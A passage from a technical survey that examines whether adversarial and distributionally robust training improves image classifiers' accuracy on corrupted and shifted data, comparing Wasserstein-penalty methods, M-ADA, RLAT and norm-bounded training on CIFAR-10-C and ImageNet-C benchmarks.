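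Here c(x, x₀) is the cost of moving an image from x₀ to x, and W_c is the average cost of the lowest-cost plan. The left side searches over all distributions, which looks intractable, while the right side treats each image separately. Since W_c already uses the lowest-cost plan, maximising over distributions and plans together gives the same value as maximising over distributions alone. Choosing both means choosing a destination for every image, and the total is the average of "loss at the destination minus γ times the cost of getting there". Each destination can be chosen independently of the others, so each term can be maximised on its own.

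The number γ sets how heavily moving an image is penalized. If the penalty is γ times half the squared distance, and the loss near an image rises with slope s, then moving the image a distance d raises the loss by sd and adds a penalty of γd²/2. The gain minus the penalty is largest at d = s/γ. An image with a slope of 2 therefore moves 0.1 when γ is 20 and 0.5 when γ is 4, while an image with a slope of 0.5 moves only 0.125 when γ is 4. Images move further where the loss rises faster, whereas norm-bounded training uses the same fixed radius for every image.

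A low enough loss under this scheme also guarantees a low average loss on nearby distributions. Sinha and colleagues' duality result implies that, for any γ, the worst average loss among distributions within transport cost ρ of 𝒟 is at most γρ plus the penalised loss above. If γ is 2 and the penalised loss is 0.3, no distribution within a cost of 0.05 has an average loss above 0.4. Applying this bound to future data takes a further statistical step, because training uses only a sample of 𝒟.

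The penalty's strength, γ, also determines how hard it is to find the worst-case image. Let κ be the largest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the image changes. The penalty bends the objective downwards at rate γ, so if γ is greater than κ, the combined surface curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak. Gradient ascent then finds the true worst case, and the ties that complicated Danskin's theorem can't occur. Sinha and colleagues prove that training under these conditions converges at about the same rate as ordinary training. Each run still takes 5 to 10 times as long.

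This only works for a smooth loss. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, so no finite κ exists. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation is then NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They recommend smooth units instead. A large γ makes the problem tractable but keeps the moves short, so they claim only "small to moderate" robustness.

### Measuring distance in learned features

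Pixel distance is a poor measure of the shifts that matter in practice. Colouring the background of a handwritten digit changes most of the image's pixels but not the digit. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures distance in the network's features, the list of numbers g(x) that its last hidden layer passes to the final classification step. The change from an original image x₀ to an altered image x is measured as half the squared distance between g(x) and g(x₀). This measure stays small when the features stay nearly the same, even if many pixels change a great deal.

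Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with the original dataset and train the network on it for a short while, 100 updates in the digit experiments.
2. Draw a set of images from the dataset. Starting from each one, take 15 gradient steps that raise the loss minus γ times the feature distance.
3. Append the altered images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for K rounds. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so the changes can accumulate.
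5. Train the network on the enlarged dataset.

Unlike Mądry and colleagues, Volpi and colleagues keep their perturbed images, which makes the procedure closer to data augmentation. Their analysis also shows that when the penalty γ on movement is large, the procedure adds roughly 1/(2γ) times the squared slope of the loss in feature space to the ordinary loss. The sloping example above gives the same amount, since moving s/γ yields a net gain of s²/(2γ). Training against nearby distributions therefore resembles ordinary training with an added penalty on steep losses.

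The digit experiments used 10,000 MNIST images for training and four other collections for testing. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, SYN has computer-generated digits, and USPS has handwritten digits from US mail. These are the accuracies in per cent with γ = 1.

| Test set | Ordinary training | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
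| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

Four rounds add about 4 to 5 points on the three sets that look least like MNIST and subtract 2 points on USPS, which looks most like it. Volpi and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off between performance on nearby and distant distributions.

The weight γ on the movement penalty hardly affects accuracy in these results. With four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stays between 30.4% and 34.6% for eleven values of γ from 0.000001 to 10,000, without a clear trend. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that γ sets the size of the ball and the ball produces the gain, since a ten-billion-fold change in γ should then have a visible effect. At the lowest values of γ the penalty is close to zero, so the limit of 15 steps is probably what keeps the images near their starting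 points. Volpi and colleagues did find that feature distance worked better than pixel distance on unseen digits, though they made that comparison only at γ = 10,000.

They also trained networks to label every pixel of computer-generated street scenes as road, car, building and so on. They trained each network on 900 images from one place in one kind of weather or light, then tested it in two other places under five conditions. The score is mean intersection over union, which for each class divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results over the classes. For networks trained on motorway scenes, one round of the method improved all 50 scores. The average for the network trained only on the motorway at night rose from 13.1 to 21.8. But for a network trained on a New York-like city in spring, nine of the ten scores fell, and the average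 dropped from 20.2 to 17.9. Evidently, the worst case for one training set doesn't resemble every real change.

### Pushing the new images further out

Single-source domain generalisation means training on one source and testing on many unseen ones. In *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020) argue that Volpi and colleagues' distance penalty keeps the new images too close to the originals. Their method, M-ADA, makes two changes.

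The main addition to the search is a reward for moving images away from the source distribution. The reward comes from an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trained on the source images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error indicates that an image has left the source distribution. The search maximises the classification loss, minus a penalty for feature distance, plus a reward for reconstruction error. It therefore favours images whose pixels differ from the source images but whose features stay close to them.

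The other change is in how the network learns from the altered images. Volpi and colleagues train several models with different values of γ and, for each test image, use the most confident one. Qiao and colleagues train a single model by meta-learning. In each round they take a trial step that lowers the loss on source images, measure the loss on the altered images after that step, then update the original weights to lower both losses. This favours updates on the source images that also help on the altered ones.

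They repeated the digit experiment and removed the components of their method one at a time.

| Training | Average accuracy on the four digit sets (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.29 |
| Volpi and colleagues' method | 54.62 |
| M-ADA | 59.49 |
| M-ADA without the reward for moving away | 55.43 |
| M-ADA without the feature-distance penalty | 58.70 |
| M-ADA without meta-learning | 58.55 |

An ensemble of Volpi and colleagues' models reached 55.8% with seven times as many weights. Qiao and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, using all 19 available corruptions instead of the usual 15. Accuracy was 56.1% with ordinary training, 58.3% with Volpi and colleagues' method and 65.6% with M-ADA. The gains over ordinary training were smaller on street scenes, at about 2 to 4 points.

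In the theory's terms, the feature-distance penalty defines the ball. Removing it lowers M-ADA's score on digits by 0.8 points, whereas removing the push outwards lowers it by 4.1. So most of M-ADA's advantage on digits seems to come from training on more unusual images, and little of it from solving a worst-case problem inside a well-defined neighbourhood.

### A theorem about ordinary adversarial training

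Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, return to Mądry and colleagues' form of the problem, with no penalty. They assume that images come from a bounded region and that the loss lies between 0 and M. Suppose that, on average over n training images, no pixel change within an l∞ radius of 2r alters a model's loss by more than τ. Then with probability at least 1 − p,

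$$\Big|\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P,\mathcal{D})\le r}R_P-R_n\Big|\;\le\;\tau+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\ln 2+2\ln(1/p)}{n}}$$

Here R_P is the model's average loss on distribution P, R_n is its average loss on the training images, d is the number of pixel values, and D is the largest total difference between two images, summed over pixel values. A model that is stable around its training images has nearly the same loss on every distribution within distance r, provided n is large enough. The stability must extend to 2r because a shifted test image may have differed from the nearest training image before the shift, and the shift can add to that difference.

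The bound doesn't grow with the size of the network, and it applies however the model became stable. But Yi and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that adversarial training produces a stable model. The loss must be smooth, any point where training could come to rest must be a global minimum, and the loss must have a single peak within the perturbation set of each training image. Mądry and colleagues, however, found many separate peaks there. Under these assumptions, the worst average loss within distance r is at most about three times the lowest achievable adversarial training loss, plus the sampling term under the square root and a term that shrinks with more training steps.

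The sampling term makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything about existing networks. For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, d is 3,072 and D can be as large as 3,072. With D at that maximum and r = 8/255, the exponent 2D/r² is about 6.2 million. For the square root to fall to 1, n would have to be a number with roughly 24 million digits, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. According to the theorem, more stability and more data ought to help. Yi and colleagues do report higher average accuracy on corrupted images after adversarial training, but the bound can't explain that improvement.

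Another version of the result uses the more forgiving W₂ distance, which averages squared distances over all images. This version requires the model to be stable out to a radius of 2r/τ. As τ shrinks, that region grows until it covers the whole image space, and the model would have to give almost the same output for every image.

### A better search for the worst distribution

Recent work has tried to strengthen the search. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, a September preprint by Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), points out a problem with Sinha and colleagues' condition on γ. A γ large enough to guarantee a single peak keeps every image so close to its starting point that robust training becomes ordinary training. Even the available bounds on how steeply AlexNet's output can change are around a million, and bounds on its curvature are no easier to obtain. At useful values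 of γ, each image moves to whichever peak is nearby.

Their idea is to share results between the searches for different images. Two images with the same label move on the same loss surface, and only their starting points differ. In one example, two images, each described by two numbers, start at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Separate searches take them to (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00), and the squared distances add up to about 36.6. If the images swap destinations, the total falls to about 28.0. The losses at the destinations don't change, so the swap improves the penalised objective, which means the separate searches didn't find the optimum. A set of moves is called cyclically monotone if no such reshuffling of destinations can reduce the total squared distance, and the true worst case always has this property. The paper's title refers to Yann Brenier, who proved a related theorem about optimal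 transport.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues base two algorithms on this property. Multi-start particle ascent (MPA) alternates gradient steps with a reassignment step, which can move an image to the destination of any other image in the batch if that improves its score. ICNN-DRO trains a second network to produce all the perturbations. This network's output is the gradient of a convex function, so it is cyclically monotone by construction.

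The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested under AutoAttack with an l2 radius of 0.5, on CIFAR-10-C, and on two sets of newly collected photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Under attack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 83.14 | 81.92 |
| Norm-bounded | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 76.81 | 79.89 |
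| Penalised, separate searches | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 76.16 | 79.20 |
| MPA | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 78.45 | 83.23 |
| ICNN-DRO | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 80.12 | 82.77 |

The better search outperforms the older adversarial methods on every test, but outperforms ordinary training only on some. MPA scores 1.3 points higher than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C, and the whole gain comes from the more severe corruptions. It scores 74.51% at severity 5, compared with 68.41% for ordinary training, but is about 2 points behind at severity 1. On the newly collected photographs, both methods do worse than ordinary training, ICNN-DRO by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.0 on CIFAR-10.2. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this, because ICNN-DRO loses 8.9 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, while ordinary training loses 6.0.

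It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from cyclical monotonicity. The two new methods waste the least transport and are the most robust, as the theory predicts. But among the older methods, the one that wastes the most is also the most accurate on CIFAR-10-C, at 81.10%. ICNN-DRO takes about six times as long to train as the norm-bounded method. In a separate test, controllers trained with ICNN-DRO balanced a pole on a cart for longest when the pole was heavier, or gravity stronger, than at any point in training. The uncertain quantities in that test are only the mass and length of the pole, so a ball around the training data has a much more concrete meaning than it does for photographs.

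### Where the argument breaks

For the theory to predict that adversarial training improves accuracy on, say, noisy photographs, the worst-case loss on the training images must be low, the training sample must represent its distribution well, and the new distribution must lie inside the ball.

Adversarial training can achieve a low worst-case loss on training images, but robust overfitting shows that this doesn't reliably carry over to test images, which weakens the guarantee but doesn't eliminate it.

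The requirement that the new distribution lie inside the ball is much harder to defend. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 brightness levels, moves roughly three quarters of the pixel values by more than the 8 levels that the usual l∞ radius permits. Its l2 length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5, eleven times the radius of 0.5 in the experiments above. In principle the Wasserstein distance could be smaller, because it allows each noisy picture to be matched with a clean picture other than its original, but clean photographs don't contain such noise. Brightening a picture by 20 levels also takes it outside the l∞ ball. Yi and colleagues concede that their bounds don't cover ImageNet-R, whose cartoons and embroideries differ from photographs in most of their pixels.

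For newly collected photographs, it isn't clear how to check whether the shift is small. Two separate samples from the same distribution lie far apart in pixels, because no picture in one has a near-copy in the other. Measuring distance in features seems more promising, but the shifts that cause errors will look large by this measure. The final step of the network uses only the features, so if a coloured background makes it misread a digit, the features must have moved far enough to change the answer.

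Adversarial training may not help even when the shift lies inside the ball. The theory limits how badly the robust model can do, but an ordinary model without any guarantee may still do better on the particular shift that occurs. This may have happened on USPS, where ordinary training beats Volpi and colleagues' method.

### What could explain gains outside the ball?

Some of the gains may come from geometry. Most of a long random change points in directions that don't affect the answer, so it isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose the boundary between two classes is nearly flat and lies an l2 distance of 0.1 from an image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value has a length of 5.5, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it crosses about 16% of the time. If adversarial training moves the boundary to a distance of 0.5, the same noise crosses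 less than once in a million tries, even though the noisy image is far outside the ball used in training. This fits the slope penalty that Volpi and colleagues derive. The wider margin should help most with noise, whose changes are independent from pixel to pixel, and less with fog, which changes whole regions together and can push in a direction the model is sensitive to.

Adversarial training may also change which features the model uses. If tiny changes can reverse a fine texture, a model that relies on that texture will have a high worst-case loss, so training will favour larger patterns such as outlines. Those patterns survive blur and may survive in a sketch. This benefit depends on the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network learned a much narrower solution, which was to ignore faint pixels.

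The results for M-ADA and the insensitivity to γ suggest that the search helps simply by adding unusual images that make the training set more varied. If so, random changes of the same kind and size should work nearly as well as the worst-case changes the search finds, with much less computation.

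## Does norm-bounded adversarial training help on corrupted images?

Early tests of norm-bounded training on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C had opposite results. Much of the disagreement is due to the perturbation radius, but the choice of ordinary network for comparison matters nearly as much.

### The conflicting results

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues) compares each of three adversarially trained ImageNet models, all released by other groups, with an ordinary model of the same architecture. These are their accuracies on ImageNet-C, in per cent.

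| Network | Training | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| ResNet-152 | Adversarial | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 21.1 | 23.9 |
| AlexNet | Universal adversarial | 22.2 | 23.1 |

Both ResNets lost about 10 points, especially on fog and contrast. Universal adversarial training, which searches for a single perturbation that works on many images, gained AlexNet one point, all of it from noise. For ResNet-50, the accuracy on noise corruptions alone, as implied by the two columns, fell from about 27% to about 18%. The robust model therefore did worse even on random pixel noise, where the wider margin from adversarial training ought to help most. Adversarially trained models also lost accuracy on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits.

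Some of the 10-point loss probably comes from the drop in clean accuracy, which averages 8.5 points for robust ImageNet models. A model that misclassifies more clean photographs will usually misclassify more foggy ones too.

However, Ford and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mądry and colleagues' l∞ models were more accurate than an ordinary model on CIFAR-10-C. Rusak and colleagues describe those results as mixed, with large drops in accuracy on certain corruptions.

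### The radius

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that the earlier comparisons used released models trained to resist attacks, with radii that nobody had adjusted for corruptions. They therefore trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a range of radii, with random crops and flips as the only other augmentation. They used a single gradient step for the small radii and ten PGD steps for l∞ radii of 8/255 and 10/255, where one-step training risks catastrophic overfitting.

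Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with an l∞ radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual radius of 8/255 gave only 73.8%. With l2 training, accuracy also rises and then falls as the radius grows.

| l2 radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (%) | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

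The best radius is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 change of 0.1 moves each value by less than half a brightness level. The corruptions are far larger. Kireev and colleagues found that the average l2 distance between clean and corrupted images ranges from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from images outside the ball used in training, where the distributional theory gives no guarantee.

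Accuracy on corrupted images falls again at larger radii because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. At an l2 radius of 0.1, the network still classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training. Larger radii lower clean accuracy further, and beyond some point the extra stability no longer makes up for the loss. That point depends on the corruption. Accuracy on frost is best at radii of 0.05 to 0.08, whereas accuracy on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, keeps rising up to 0.5.

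In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. They train one copy of a network on clean images and another on adversarial examples, average the two sets of weights as training proceeds, and periodically restart both copies from the average. If a method like this kept clean accuracy high at larger radii, the best radius for corruptions might also increase.

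Kireev and colleagues chose their radii using the same corruptions on which they report results, which could overstate the method's benefit. To check, they repeated the selection with four other corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The best radius changed only for l∞ training on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, and the test accuracy there stayed the same. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the main test. In a much wider network, l2 training also raises accuracy, from 75.6% to 85.5%.

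The radius doesn't fully explain why the results differ. Mądry and colleagues' models used a radius of 8/255. At that radius, Ford and colleagues saw a gain, while Kireev and colleagues saw a slight loss. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to differences in the network and training settings.

### Which corruptions improve?

The average hides large differences between corruptions. These are Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

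| Corruption | Ordinary | l2 radius 0.1 | l2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| Impulse noise | 51.4 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| Glass blur | 56.6 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Snow | 82.8 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 86.9 | 79.7 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 77.5 | 61.5 |
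| Brightness | 93.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.4 | 86.9 | 82.4 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 89.9 | 86.5 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 |

Adversarial training at the best radius improves accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions. The three kinds of noise account for about two thirds of the total gain, and without them average accuracy rises by only 3.7 points, from 80.1% to 83.8%. Accuracy falls by 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. In Kireev and colleagues' own figures, average accuracy on snow, frost, fog and brightness falls by about half a point, although they write that adversarial training helps with every family of corruptions.

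Yi and colleagues found the same pattern with a 34-layer ResNet at the highest corruption severity. Training at an l∞ radius of 2/255 raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 34.8% to 80.2%, but lowered accuracy on foggy images from 67.0% to 41.0% and on low-contrast images from 36.8% to 16.1%. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and shade, while high-frequency waves alternate every few pixels and make up fine texture and sharp edges. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, so a small perturbation can swamp the fine texture but barely affects the broad areas.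 A network trained against such perturbations learns to depend less on fine detail. It should then perform better under corruptions that mainly alter fine detail and worse under those that mainly alter broad areas.

This fits much of the table. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression disturb fine detail, and accuracy rises sharply on all of them. Blur removes fine detail, and accuracy rises on all four blurs, though by only 3 to 6 points on all but glass blur. Accuracy falls on fog, which adds a smooth haze, and on lowered contrast, which weakens every wave in proportion and so removes the most from the strong low-frequency ones.

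The results on brightness are harder to explain. Changing the brightness alters an image almost uniformly, so the change has the lowest possible frequency, and the strongest brightness change is larger in l2 distance than the strongest fog. Yet adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy on brightness by only 1.3 points. Even at a radius of 1, accuracy is 79.0% on brightness, compared with 54.1% on fog.

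A likely reason is that a uniform shift leaves most differences between neighbouring pixels intact, whereas fog and low contrast shrink them. Suppose a shape is 40 levels lighter than its background, and a corruption cuts the contrast to a tenth, leaving a difference of 4. During training at an l∞ radius of 2, the attack could erase any 4-level difference by darkening the shape by 2 levels and lightening the background by 2. The network therefore learned not to rely on such faint differences, but low-contrast images contain few stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which ignored faint pixels altogether, was an extreme case of this.

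Yi and colleagues similarly argue that fog, brightness and contrast corruptions shrink the pixel values, making a fixed radius proportionally larger, and they find that smaller radii work better on all three. Consistent with this, Kireev and colleagues find that accuracy at low contrast falls from 76.4% to 72.3% at a radius of just 0.01 and to 44.0% at a radius of 1. But the frequency account predicts this decline too. Adding a smooth pattern of light and dark patches without reducing the contrast of the objects underneath could separate the two explanations. The frequency account predicts that accuracy would still fall, while the contrast account predicts little change.

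### How much depends on the baseline?

At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, Yi and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues report similar averages. Ordinary training scores 57.8% in Yi and colleagues' experiments and 57.9% in Kireev and colleagues', while adversarial training scores between 71.0% and 73.8% in both, depending on the norm. Because the two groups used different networks and code, their agreement is good evidence that the gain over ordinary training is real on CIFAR-10.

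Yi and colleagues also ran the experiment with images enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side, and the gain nearly disappeared. Again, these are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Original size | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.8 | 68.6 |
| l2 adversarial | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| l∞ adversarial | 73.8 | 72.5 |

Enlarging the images adds no information, but it raises the ordinary network's accuracy by 11 points and hardly changes that of the adversarially trained networks, so the gain from l∞ training shrinks from 16 points to 4. l∞ training still helps on noise, but its benefit on blur is fragile. On zoom blur, enlarging the images raises the ordinary network's accuracy from 63.9% to 90.3%, and l∞ training then lowers it to 80.2%.

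A more recent comparison also depends on its baseline. On CIFAR-10-C, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' norm-bounded network scored 79.9%, 2 points below their ordinary network (81.9%). Kireev and colleagues' network with an l2 radius of 0.5 scored nearly the same, 79.4%, but that was about 5 points above their ordinary network (74.6%).

Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training helped very little on ImageNet-100. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with the best l∞ radius and 48.4% with the best l2 radius. The l2-trained network was 2.5 points ahead of the ordinary one at the highest severity but 0.8 points behind at the lowest. These photographs are 224 pixels wide, and the result resembles the one for enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Small images may make ordinary networks unusually fragile and so give adversarial training more room to help, but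 neither group tested this directly.

Yi and colleagues' own results on the full ImageNet-C are very different from those of other studies. They report that l2 training at a radius of 0.25 raised a ResNet-34's average accuracy from 15.0% to 36.3%, and that l∞ training at 2/255 raised it to 33.4%. The problem is the 15.0% baseline, which is lower than the 21.1% that Rusak and colleagues measured for AlexNet, although the ResNet-34 classifies 74.0% of clean images correctly and AlexNet only about 56%. Even under changed brightness, usually a mild corruption, Yi and colleagues' ordinary network gets only 33.7% right. Severity can't explain the contrast with other studies, since they all averaged over the same five levels.

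The 21-point gain that Yi and colleagues report for l2 training is not good evidence that adversarial training helps on ImageNet-C. An ordinary ResNet-34 should score between AlexNet's 21.1% and ResNet-50's 39.2%, which would put the real effect of l2 training anywhere between a gain of 15 points and a loss of 3. Yi and colleagues also report large gains on ImageNet-C's fog and contrast corruptions, which conflicts with their own CIFAR-10-C results and with Rusak and colleagues' findings on ImageNet. Processing the corrupted images differently for the ordinary network could produce such numbers, but this is only a guess.

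Their experiments with adversarial pre-training showed smaller gains. They trained networks on ImageNet, then retrained them in the ordinary way on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Average accuracy at the highest corruption severity was 69.7% after ordinary pre-training and 70.7% after l∞ adversarial pre-training.

Yi and colleagues also tried the method on text, where they perturbed the vectors that represent words in BERT, a language model. L2 training raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.5% when they trained the model to judge short film reviews and tested it on long ones. On four pairs of datasets for rating how similar two sentences are, it helped on two and slightly hurt on two.

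### Confidence on corrupted images

Misclassifying a foggy image does less harm when the network's confidence is low. The expected calibration error measures how well confidence matches accuracy. Kireev and colleagues sort predictions into 15 bins by the probability the network assigns to its answer, take the gap between average probability and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If the predictions in a bin have an average probability of 0.90 and 75% of them are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points.

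On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error fell from 16.6% with ordinary training to 10.8% with l∞ training and 10.5% with l2 training. Adversarial training does more than make every prediction more cautious, which temperature rescaling could do more simply by dividing the network's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. When Kireev and colleagues applied this rescaling, with the constant chosen on clean images, the error was still 11.3% for ordinary training and 5.8% for l2 training. On clean images, l2 training slightly increased calibration error, from 2.9% to 3.7%.

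Calibration keeps improving as the radius grows, even after accuracy has begun to fall. But good calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful, because one that gave all ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 for every image would be perfectly calibrated and unable to tell the classes apart.

The benefit again mostly disappears on ImageNet-100. The calibration error on corrupted images is 10.0% with ordinary training, 9.4% with l2 training and 12.4% with l∞ training. Temperature rescaling lowers the error to 6.4% for ordinary training and 6.5% for l2 training.

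### Searching by perceptual distance

If l2 balls work better than l∞ balls, a distance closer to human judgement might work better still. The learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, compares two images by the signals they produce inside a neural network:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here φ_l(x) is the vector of activations at layer l, and the weights α_l come from a dataset of people's judgements about which images look more alike. Volpi and colleagues also measured distance between images using their features, but only at the network's last hidden layer.

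LPIPS tracks the damage from most corruptions better than pixel distance does. At the highest severity, brightness has a larger l2 distance than fog (12.95 against 10.20) but a much smaller LPIPS distance (0.132 against 0.332), and it harms accuracy much less. As elastic distortions become more severe, their l2 distance from the original falls, while their LPIPS distance dips slightly and then rises. Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS correlates better than l2 distance with an ordinary network's error rate for every family of corruptions except noise. However, LPIPS does not predict which corruptions adversarial training will help with. The strongest contrast change and the strongest impulse noise are both far from the original in LPIPS (0.386 and 0.452), but l2 training hurts accuracy on the contrast change and improves it on the impulse noise.

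Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, searches for the worst image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. This takes a lot of computation because LPIPS distance depends on a neural network, so an image can't simply be clipped back into the permitted set. Their more exact attack solves a large system of equations at each step and then searches for a nearby image that meets the limit. For training they use a quicker version, Fast PAT, which still takes ten steps per image. It penalizes images that exceed the limit and raises the penalty's weight on a fixed schedule.

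Kireev and colleagues replace this with a cheaper problem. Split the network into a first part φ, which turns the image into signals, and a second part h, which turns the signals into an answer. If LPIPS used only that one layer, the search would be

$$\max_{\delta}\,L\big(h(\phi(x+\delta)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

They change the signals directly instead of the image:

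$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\,L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\epsilon$$

The second problem drops the requirement that some real image produces the altered signals. Every permitted image in the first problem corresponds to a permitted change in the second, so the second maximum is at least as high. The second problem's constraint is an l2 ball, which is easy to enforce.

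Their full method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training or RLAT, does this at several layers at once.

1. Run the unaltered image through the network and compute the loss.
2. In one backward pass, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the output of the first convolution and the outputs of the four later stages of the network.
3. At each of these places, add a change in the direction of the gradient. Its length is a limit that depends on the layer's size and depth.
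4. Run the network again with all the changes in place, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

The distances now come from the network being trained, so the original LPIPS weights no longer apply, and Kireev and colleagues set the limits by trial and error. They report these results.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | Hours on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 0.8 |
| l2 adversarial | 83.4 | 1.3 |
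| Fast PAT | 80.6 | 9.4 |
| RLAT | 84.1 | 1.8 |

In their breakdown by severity, Fast PAT averages 82.4% instead of 80.6%, but both figures are below l2 training. RLAT's advantage over l2 training is small but probably real, since three runs averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. RLAT is still weak in fog and at low contrast, where it scores about a point below l2 training. On ImageNet-100, it reaches 48.8%, only 1.3 points above ordinary training. Fast PAT scores 45.2% there, with a clean accuracy of just 71.5%, but Kireev and colleagues used the model Laidlaw and colleagues had released and did not tune its radius for corruptions. Even so, Fast PAT is the best of the purely adversarial methods at the highest severity, at 29.1%.

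RLAT is more useful as an addition to other methods than on its own. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, scores 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C by itself, which is better than RLAT, and the two together reach 88.5%. On ImageNet-100, adding RLAT raises AugMix's accuracy on corrupted images from 52.3% to 54.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. When AugMix also penalizes inconsistent predictions for different versions of an image, adding RLAT raises accuracy on corrupted images from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowers clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%.

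## How can adversarial training raise accuracy on ordinary and shifted images at once?

Norm-bounded training usually lowers clean accuracy, even at the small radii that help most on corrupted images. AdvProp and PyramidAT, two methods developed at Google, raised both clean and out-of-distribution accuracy, largely because they are not designed to resist attacks.

### Why clean accuracy usually falls

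Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that in some settings a classifier can't have both high clean and high adversarial accuracy. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a numerical version of their example. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and one strong feature that equals y 90% of the time. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

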